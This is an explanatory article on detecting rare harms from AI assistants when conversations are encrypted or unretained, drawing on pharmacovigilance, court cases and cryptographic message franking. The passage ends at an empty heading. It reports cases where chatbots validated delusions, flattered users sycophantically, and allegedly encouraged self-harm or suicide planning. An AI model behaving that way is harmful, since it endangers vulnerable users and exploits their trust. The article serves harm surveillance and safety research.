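# Detecting harms from deployed AI assistants when interaction data stays private

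## Rare harms and who can read the conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In a very small share of conversations, an assistant contributes to serious harm, for instance by encouraging self-harm or by agreeing with a delusion until the user acts on it. Developers and regulators want to find these cases, and the obvious way is to read the conversations or have software read them. But encryption, short retention periods and models that run on the user's own phone put a growing number of conversations out of reach. For those conversations they need indirect methods, many of which come from public health, where "surveillance" means continually collecting evidence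 about harm across a population.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users converse with invented characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. The company had the messages on its servers, but the wider public learned of the case only when his mother sued late that year, accusing Character.AI of sexually and emotionally abusing her son (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). More families sued, and in 2026 the company settled the cases for an undisclosed amount, so there was no verdict on what part the chatbot had played.

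### Misuse, risk factors and harm

Misuse, risk factors and harm are distinct, though discussions of such cases often conflate them. Misuse depends on what the user intends, and the request itself is the evidence, as when someone asks for working malware or a plan to hurt a neighbour. A risk factor is a feature of the text, such as an assistant affirming a delusion, that makes harm more likely but does not show that harm occurred. Harm is what happens in a person's life, such as a hospital admission or a death. A harmful interaction is a conversation, or a series of conversations, with an AI assistant that contributes to real harm to the user or someone else, even if there was no misuse and the text does not look alarming.

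Alarming language in a conversation is an unreliable sign of harm. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) says that OpenAI's model should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. That conversation would be full of the words a filter looks for, but most likely nobody is in danger. Another user might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, get a confident wrong answer in a neutral tone, and end up in hospital. Only a reader who knew the pharmacology would notice the error.

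Harm may also come after the chat. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who had delusions, including the woman in the title. She waited offline, so the chat log would include this only if she later told ChatGPT about it. When a user stops chatting, the provider can't tell from the log whether they were hospitalized or just got bored.

Clinicians can learn things from a patient's medical history that the chats may not contain, such as whether an episode of psychosis is the patient's first. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical center involved people in their first episode.

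Surveillance has to discover unanticipated harms, estimate how often they happen, and test whether the assistant caused them. These tasks need different evidence. Discovery requires free text or a person's own account, because nobody can write a filter for a harm that hasn't been described. A few detailed examples may be enough to identify a new harm.

To calculate the rate of a harm, an investigator needs a fairly complete count of cases and the number of people or conversations exposed, which individual stories don't provide. Fifty cases would be a rate of 1 in 2,000 among 100,000 users, but 1 in 2 million among 100 million.

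Establishing causation is even harder, because people in the early stages of psychosis may talk to an assistant more than other people do, and some would have fallen ill anyway. To isolate the assistant's effect, a researcher needs a comparison group, such as similar people who did not use the assistant or who used a different version of it. Even a complete archive of chats has no data on people who never used the assistant.

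### Who can read a conversation

A language model processes the words of a conversation, so in all current products the text has to be readable somewhere while the model generates its reply. Products differ in where that happens and in what remains afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who can read the text | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps logs | The provider's software and authorised staff | Consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; Character.AI |
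| Zero data retention (ZDR) | The provider's software during the request; nobody at the provider afterwards | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces, for business customers with a ZDR agreement |
| Customer holds storage or keys | The customer; the provider's software during the request | ChatGPT Enterprise with customer-managed keys; Amazon Bedrock with logs in the customer's own account |
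| Client-side encryption | The user, for the stored history | Proton's Lumo; OpenAI announced a plan for ChatGPT in 2025 |
| Confidential computing | The user, and a program inside protected hardware | Apple's Private Cloud Compute; Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp; Google's Private AI Compute |
| Model on the user's device | The user | Apple's on-device models; Gemini Nano on Android phones; open-weight models in Ollama or LM Studio |

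Staff don't necessarily read all the logs they have access to. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Providers therefore rely on software that flags individual conversations or, like Anthropic's Clio, uses language models to summarize what many users talk about.

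Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. A program can still check the text as it passes through, but if a family complains in March about a conversation in January, the provider has no record to review. The business that built the app may have kept its own copy. It knows its users but may know little about the model. Customer-held encryption keys similarly let a company cut off the provider's access to stored chats, but they do not hide an employee's chats from the employer.

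With client-side encryption, the user's device holds the keys and the server stores text it cannot decipher. This protects the stored history, but does not by itself protect the message the model is answering. Lumo, for example, decrypts that message on Proton's servers for as long as the reply takes. Confidential computing addresses this gap by processing the text in hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. The user's device first checks which program is running there, a step called attestation. That program could include a safety check that sends out an alert without releasing the text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are part of a wider effort to monitor conversations that staff cannot read.

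When a model runs on the user's own device, no data has to leave the device. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it. A developer who has neither the number of users nor the cases of harm can't calculate how often harm occurs.

### The fight over stored chats

Two recent court cases have shown users that anyone with legal power over a provider may be able to access its logs.

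The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers joined in (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their work. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, so users could no longer erase a chat by deleting it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the Times continued to demand that OpenAI keep a set of user data from April to September 2025.

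The parties also disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed in October to search that sample itself and produce only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

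Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so 20 million was a large reduction, and the removal of identifying details and a protective order further limited users' exposure. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given their text to the company voluntarily. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as saying that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users’ privacy interests" against relevance. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI was hiding logs and datasets, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists court filings as late as October 2026.

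The order exposed a great deal of private text, but even this sample would be of limited use for detecting harm. It is a random draw of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it may include only one evening of an exchange that went on for weeks. Because the identifying details have been removed, nobody can find out what happened to a user after the last message.

OpenAI responded by promising to put chats out of its own reach. In September 2025 Altman wrote that the company was developing features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees". Two months later Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, announced in the post against the Times that OpenAI's long-term plan included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small team of human reviewers.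 A company in litigation has its own reasons to favor this plan, since it cannot hand over text that it cannot decrypt.

Stuckey's examples of what might reach a reviewer are threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. These are mostly things a user types. A conversation in which the assistant flatters someone into a delusion over several weeks may contain none of them. The automated systems could have a category for that harm, but somebody has to define it first, so the plan most hinders the discovery of harms that nobody has defined yet.

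The Character.AI case shows that chat logs can be put up for sale when the company that made the privacy promises fails. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put the platform up for auction. The auction included the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The opening offer of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated one day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder.

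The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the asset sale. They pointed to chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and to a privacy policy that had told users the company did not sell personal information for money (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Regulators generally want companies to watch for users in danger, but the sale also included the results of that monitoring, the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

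Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that chat histories move with the platform so that users can keep reading them, and that the deal excludes accounts of users under 18. That exclusion depends on the ages in the company's records. The states told the court that minors had used the service without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, and Brinsa infers that many children's chats are probably in accounts labelled as adult. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026.

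### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Reading users' conversations after release is fraught, so developers have reason to look for harms beforehand. Testing before release can catch common failures, but it will probably miss rare ones because it covers far fewer conversations than the assistant will have once deployed.

Suppose that each trial has the same small probability *p* of producing the harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials pass without a single case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

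(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a harm rule out only rates above about 1 in 333. Even 10,000 such trials do not rule out a rate of 1 in 3,333, which is thirty times higher than 1 in 100,000.

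Developers can also use the rule to work out how large a trial has to be. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 users. A trial with 3,000 users would turn up no cases 97 times out of 100.

This favourable version assumes that testers resemble real users, that the trial lasts as long as the harm takes to develop, and that someone recognises the one case when it occurs. A scripted test conversation meets none of these conditions. It can reveal a risk factor but not an actual harm, because it involves no real user who could lose a job or stop taking medication.

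Developers can test models on hard cases instead of a random sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad responses. Automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Concentrating on hard cases makes failures common enough to measure with a thousand trials, but the developer must already know which cases are hard. OpenAI also notes that the error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic, so they do not show how often failures occur among users.

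An imaginary assistant has 10 million monthly users, and a harm affects 1 in 100,000 of them each month. That makes 100 cases a month, or about one every seven hours. The comparisons that follow use these numbers to show how many of the 100 cases each method would find, what else it would pick up, and what is left for surveillance to do.

The example also shows why cause is hard to establish. Suppose the harm is a first episode of psychosis that would not have happened without the assistant. If such episodes begin in about 25 of every 100,000 people a year, a round figure in line with population studies, then roughly 200 of the 10 million users would have one in any month even without the assistant. The 100 additional cases bring the total to about 300. An investigator with a list of all 300 patients could not tell from the list alone which 100 cases the assistant caused.

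### What provider logs can yield

Central logs allow counts that no test before release can give. From ChatGPT traffic in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap. The following month, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. At that scale, the estimates would amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

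Logs also let a provider compare traffic before and after a change. OpenAI estimated that its update had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations. A company that kept no logs could not have made that comparison on real traffic.

The shares themselves are uncertain. OpenAI called them an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods and its users changed, and they are now more than a year old. They are also so small that false positives could outnumber true cases. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 ordinary users would produce a figure of 0.07% even if there were no real cases. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases, but it published no error rates for these estimates. Human review is imperfect too, since OpenAI's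 clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time when they judged whether a model's response was desirable.

The estimates are also based on what users wrote, so they don't show whether ChatGPT caused harm. Many people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would have had them without ChatGPT, and some may have got good help from it. If the imaginary assistant had 10 million users in a week, 0.07% would be 7,000 people. Some of the month's 100 harmed users may be among them, but others may never have typed anything a classifier would notice. To find out who was harmed, someone has to learn what happened to users afterwards. Drug regulators, who cannot watch patients take their pills, have long got that information by asking patients and doctors to report it.

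## Reports from users, families and clinicians

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It injured about 10,000 unborn children, many of whom had malformed limbs, before the doctors Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked the injuries to the drug in 1961. The injuries were so unusual that each doctor needed only a few cases to suspect it. Doctors elsewhere had seen such children too, but most had no office to report the cases to.

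### How drug regulators collect suspicions

Britain set up such an office in 1964. Its Yellow Card scheme is named after the yellow forms on which doctors described suspected reactions. Unsolicited accounts of suspected harm like these are called spontaneous reports, and patients in Britain have been able to send their own since 2005. The World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling national reports in 1968, with ten countries. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the WHO's database, VigiBase, which passed 10 million reports in 2014 and now holds tens of millions.

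In the United States, patients and clinicians can report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which must pass reports on as regulations specify. On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces both FAERS, the database for drug reports, and the separate system for vaccines (CIDRAP, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*). AEMS merges seven databases, and the FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter (PharmTech, 2026). The rules on what companies must submit have not changed (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

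A valid drug safety report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and a suspected reaction. "Identifiable" means only that there is evidence of a real person, so an age or a set of initials can be enough. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. This standard is deliberately low because doctors who had to be certain would delay reporting the early cases, which are especially valuable.

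Staff then translate the free text into a shared vocabulary. If one patient writes that her stomach turned and another that he felt sick all morning, a search for "nausea" should find both reports. The FDA and regulators in many other countries use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA).

Analysts who review reports of drug reactions also have to remove duplicates. A patient, her hospital and the manufacturer may each report the same reaction, and three copies of one case can look like a cluster of cases. Software looks for duplicates by comparing ages, dates, drugs and reactions, and gives more weight to matches on rare details. Duplicates are harder to identify when reports disclose less about the patient.

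Reports suit private conversations because they don't require logs. The person affected, or someone close to them, decides what to disclose and to whom. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop can report a harm as easily as someone who uses ChatGPT, and encryption on a provider's servers doesn't prevent reporting. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the assistant and make the effort to report it, and most harms go unreported.

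### Judging cause one case at a time

Once a report is on file, an assessor can grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The WHO and the Uppsala centre use six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (more data are needed) and unassessable. The grade depends largely on whether the patient improves after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the reaction returns when they take it again (rechallenge). If another illness could explain the event equally well, the grade is usually no higher than "possible".

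The 1981 Naranjo scale applies the same reasoning through ten scored questions. For example, a reaction that began after the drug was given scores 2 points, and an unknown answer scores 0. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, where doctors found no physical illness or drug use and treated him with benzodiazepines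 against his will. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

On the Naranjo scale, the timing gives 2 points, and the ward's examination arguably gives 1 for objective confirmation. His recovery adds little, because he also had treatment and episodes of mania usually end anyway. The question about other causes adds 2 points if there are none and subtracts 1 if there are. Mania often begins in a person's twenties, whether or not they use a chatbot. An assessor who considers that a sufficient alternative explanation would score the case 2, or "possible", while one who does not would score it 5, or "probable". The scale's question about the drug's concentration in the blood has no counterpart here.

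Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. That seems fair, and it's about as much as one case can show. With the imaginary assistant, 200 of the 300 users who have a first episode of psychosis each month would have fallen ill anyway, and many of their families could report a story much like this man's.

### Where people report harm from AI now

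Users of the main assistants can press a thumbs-down or report button, but the reports go to the company, and outsiders cannot count how many concern real harm. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) found at least two major providers where a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has refused. A user who discovers this has good reason never to press the button in the chats that matter most. The buttons also rate only single replies, and a user in the middle of a delusion may well give the assistant a thumbs-up.

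Public databases take reports about any kind of AI. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit an incident for editors to review. By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1828. Few of the recent entries concern conversations. The latest batch includes a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and a voice-cloning scam in Taiwan. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts the same entries by type of risk and severity but adds no new cases. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Harm Report* is a form on which people describe their own experiences with algorithmic systems, good or bad.

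Most entries about chatbots in the AI Incident Database come from the press. In early November 2026, the database added a case from a New York Times article about a woman in Seattle who died after ChatGPT allegedly guided her through reducing her seizure medication. Another new entry concerned a North Carolina student who, according to her parents' lawsuit, planned her suicide with Google's Gemini on a school laptop. Her parents learned of this because school software had flagged one of her documents. The case reached the database through a court filing and then a Reuters story, and probably would not have done so if the parents had not sued.

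Journalists also choose the most severe cases. Chung et al. (2026) analysed press coverage of psychiatric harm from generative AI and found that it concentrated on suicides, particularly of young people. A database built from news reports therefore overrepresents deaths and may miss people who lost their savings or stopped seeing their friends.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to gather news articles and takes no direct reports. Balendran and colleagues, whose proposal for AI is discussed below, cited 10,196 incidents and hazards there in 2024. That number covers all kinds of AI and includes hazards, which are events that might have caused harm but did not. The monitor's entry *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) states that the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered these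 harms", a conclusion no drug-safety assessor would draw from a few news stories. An AI model wrote that sentence, and a disclaimer says it does not represent the OECD's official views.

The Human Line Project in Canada has more direct contact with the people concerned. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle, convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, started cutting off relatives. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026, many with chat logs. It also runs a support group of about 400 vetted members, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. But the project can only reach people who have heard of it. The Pulitzer Center tells of Jim, who had a psychotic episode while using Grok, xAI's chatbot. He found the group by chance a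 few months later, when the news feed on his new phone showed him an article about Brisson.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses submitted to the project's web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of 237 responses, 185 remained after duplicates and those with too little detail were removed, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinically experienced raters judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people had gone to hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

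Second-hand reports described different problems from users' own. Isolation appears in 84% of the second-hand reports and 31% of the first-hand ones, and loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) in 60% and 22%. But 20 of the 95 users described the chatbot encouraging harm, compared with only one of the 90 other reporters. Families can see that someone has withdrawn, but they usually can't see the conversations with the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may also write mainly about the more severe cases. A reporting system would need families' accounts to find many of the people who are too ill to know it, and users' accounts to learn much about what the assistant had written.

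Pairs of trained raters often disagreed about these texts. In 71% of reports, both raters gave the same answer on whether delusions were present, a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm. MedDRA has terms for the medical outcomes, but there is no standard term for an assistant that affirms a delusion.

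Clinicians also publish cases or describe them to reporters. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated twelve patients hospitalized with what he considers AI-induced psychosis, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. Clinicians' accounts are the best on diagnosis and treatment, but there are few of them, and a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbot use will not learn of it. Lawsuits reveal more of the conversation. The families of Sewell Setzer and of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long exchanges with ChatGPT, submitted complete conversation records in court, according to *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026). These reports come from bereaved parents and their lawyers, who select cases they can win, and a settlement can end a case before anyone rules on the cause.

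### Proposals for a reporting system

Doctors have an established channel for reporting suspected harms from drugs, but no equivalent exists for general-purpose AI assistants, partly because they are not medicines. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists incident reporting among what commercial chatbots lack.

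Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) set out an early and detailed plan for applying drug-safety methods to AI. They wanted patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers and regulators to be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", along with the system's version and the sequence of events that led to the error. Reports without sensitive data could go on GitHub, where programmers track bugs, and the rest into a private database.

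They had hospital software in mind, which has a trained operator and a fixed task. A general assistant has neither, and the most useful reports about it would also be the most sensitive. Their proposal for establishing cause is easier to apply to assistants. They suggest reproducibility tests, in which investigators recreate the conditions of an error. With a chatbot, an investigator could take a transcript that a user has shared, stop just before a reply that affirmed a delusion, and have the same model write that reply 1,000 times. If 400 of the new replies affirmed the delusion, the original was not a rare accident, and repeating the test on the next version would show whether an update had helped. Drug regulators cannot run such a test, because they cannot return a patient to the day before the first dose. However, the test covers only the assistant's behavior, not its effect on the user,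 and it requires the company to keep its retired models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and cites the American systems for drugs and vaccines as precedents. It explains that designers of a reporting system must decide which events to report, what information to include, who must report, who may do so voluntarily, and who receives the results. The 2026 proposals focus on mental health. Chung et al. call for structured safety surveillance, and Morrin et al. want it to follow people prospectively and relate harms to model releases and updates.

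Only 86 of the 185 reports in Morrin and colleagues' data gave a starting date for the harm, and those dates cluster in the second and third quarters of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree and flatter, and in the same month it let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Either change could explain the cluster, but so could growth in the number of users. The form for relatives and friends recorded the platform the person had used but not the model.

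### What a chatbot report should contain

The four elements of a valid drug report are easy to adapt to AI assistants: an affected person, a reporter, a suspect assistant and a suspected harm. A sister who knows only that her brother used "some AI app" and ended up in hospital can provide all four, and a system that rejected her report would miss the case. Investigating it would require more information, and no single person has all of it.

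| Item | Who can supply it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Product and exact model version, with dates | The app or the provider | Comparing reports before and after an update |
| System prompt (the operator's instructions to the model, usually hidden from the user) | The business that built the app | Telling a fault in the model from a fault in its instructions |
| Memory settings and stored memories | The user's account | Finding out what earlier chats contributed |
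| Length and intensity of use | The account history; relatives | Checking that use came before symptoms, and how heavy it was |
| Outcome, treatment and whether use stopped | Clinician, user or family | Judging severity and any dechallenge |
| Earlier illness, medicines and drug use | Clinician or user | Weighing other causes |
| Transcript | The user, by consent | Reading and replaying what the assistant wrote |

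Most users do not know their model version, and the name in the menu can stay the same while the model behind it changes. A report form inside the app could fill in the version and memory settings automatically and show them to users before they send the report. Morrin and colleagues offer a workable definition of intensive use: use that takes up most of a person's waking hours or involves repeated sessions of eight hours or more, or overnight. They found it in 42 of the 185 reports.

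The transcript should stay optional because it may describe a partner's affair or a friend's illness, and a user in an acute episode may be unable to give meaningful consent. The reporting system could accept the family's account first and ask for the transcript after the user recovers, if the user still has it. Donated transcripts are also a source for research. Recipients need to know whether a transcript is genuine, because screenshots are easy to forge and exported text files are easy to edit. A provider that keeps logs can check the transcript against them, but this isn't possible under zero data retention or client-side encryption.

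### How to check a transcript that nobody stored

Encrypted messaging services faced this problem first. If Bob sends Alice a threat, Alice can show it to the service, but the service has never seen the text and cannot rule out that she invented it. According to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, Facebook addressed this with message franking, named after the stamp a post office puts on a letter.

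It relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Bob's app computes a short code, or tag, from the message and a random number. The tag reveals nothing about the message, but in practice nobody can later find a different message that fits it. The function that produces the tag, called HMAC, takes a key and a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the result completely. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out these steps:

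1. Bob's app draws a random number *N*, puts it inside the message *M* and computes the franking tag *T* = HMAC(*N*, *M*). It encrypts the message and sends it with *T*.
2. Facebook can see *T* but not *M*. With a secret key *K* of its own it computes a reporting tag *R* = HMAC(*K*, *T* and context), where the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards everything to Alice.
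3. Alice's app decrypts the message, finds *N* and recomputes *T*. If the result does not match, the app discards the message unseen, so Bob cannot send a threat that she would be unable to report. Otherwise the app stores the message with its tags.
4. If Alice reports the message, her app sends *M*, *N*, *R* and the context. Facebook recomputes *T*, then *R*. A match shows that Bob's device really sent those words.

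Facebook has to keep only the key, not the message or the tags. Unreported messages stay private, and reporting a message does not violate the encryption's guarantee because a participant chose to disclose the text, as *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues. Bob does lose some deniability. *SoK* (2023) explains that he can no longer deny to Facebook that he wrote the message, but he can still deny it to anyone who lacks the key.

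When messages are franked one at a time, a user can mislead a moderator by leaving some out of a report. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example in which Alice reports Bob's reply but omits the message he was replying to, so he seems to be mocking her loss. In the paper's scheme, the platform counts how many messages each person has sent and received, and its stamp covers those counts. A moderator who receives messages 4 and 7 can then tell which came first and that two messages between them are missing.

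Part of this is simpler for an AI assistant. Facebook needs two tags because it never sees the message, but a server running a language model has the text in memory while it generates the reply. The server could stamp the exchange, send the stamp to the user's device and delete the text. Under confidential computing, the program inside the protected hardware would do the stamping. The stamp could also cover the model version and a commitment to the system prompt. The user would never see the prompt, but an investigator could later demand it from the company and check it against the commitment to confirm it was the one in use.

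The harder change is making the check trustworthy, because an AI company would be checking evidence against its own product, whereas Facebook has little stake in whether Alice or Bob is right. If the company alone held the key, it could declare a damaging transcript false and nobody could prove otherwise. A digital signature would prevent this, because anyone can verify it with a public key. But it would also let a blackmailer or an abusive ex-partner who obtained a signed chat prove that it was real, which Facebook's design deliberately avoids. Giving the checking key to both the company and a regulator would be a compromise. Facebook replaces its key periodically, but families may report a conversation long after it happened, so someone would also have to keep old keys for years.

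Users may also hesitate to report a harmful chat because the report would expose their own messages. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) examines this worry among people who report harassment on encrypted services. In a chat with an assistant, the user's messages may be far more intimate than the replies. But a report can't simply leave them out, because a reply that affirms a delusion means something different if the user had asked for a scene in a novel.

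According to Xing and colleagues, existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, when and in what context. Their system, VCT, links each question and answer to the one before it, including in the branches that form when users edit old prompts or ask for new replies. It then combines all branches and chats into one code for the account, which both the user and the provider sign. Their prototype added 0.9% to the storage needed for a chat with 21 kilobytes of text.

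The stamp is useless without the text, so it doesn't help if the user has deleted the chat or lost the phone. It also helps little when the model runs entirely on the user's own computer, because no outside server applies the stamp and the user can alter the software. An investigator would have to treat such a transcript like any other witness statement, and could test it by giving the same model the same words.

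## How many harms go unreported

To learn how many drug reactions go unreported, researchers need a count of cases that doesn't depend on anyone reporting them. They study a limited group of patients intensively, for instance by reviewing hospital records, then check which of the reactions they find were also reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed such a comparison. The median underreporting rate was 94%.

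The middle half of the studies' under-reporting rates ran from 82% to 98%, so a drug regulator might receive from 2 to 18 reports for every 100 reactions. Doctors did not reliably report serious reactions more often. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. In another 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. The true rates may be higher, because a search of medical records misses patients who never told a doctor.

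Later estimates vary too. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, calculated that 6.1% of drug-induced kidney injuries at a hospital in Amiens reached the French reporting system. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, calculated 12.9% for a hospital in Angers. French law requires health professionals to report such reactions. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national programme received reports on 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, while a single Australian centre reported 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

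At the median underreporting rate, the imaginary assistant's 100 cases a month would produce about 6 reports. Someone who has only those reports can't infer the 100 cases, because 6 reports could come from 33 cases if 82% go unreported, or from 300 if 98% do. If the families of the 200 users whose psychosis has other causes also suspected the assistant and reported just as often, they would add about 12 reports.

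Small counts also make changes hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the harm to 200 cases a month, and the expected number of reports rises from 6 to 12. When 6 are expected, chance alone produces 12 or more in about one month out of 50. An office that waited for 12 reports before investigating would have few false alarms, but it would miss the doubling in almost half of all months.

The 94% figure describes drugs and is only an analogy for AI assistants, whose rate could be higher or lower. A hospital could measure the rate for chatbots much as the drug studies did. Its psychiatrists would spend a year asking every new patient with psychosis or mania about chatbot use, and then check how many of the suspected cases had been reported to any database.

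### Why people do not report

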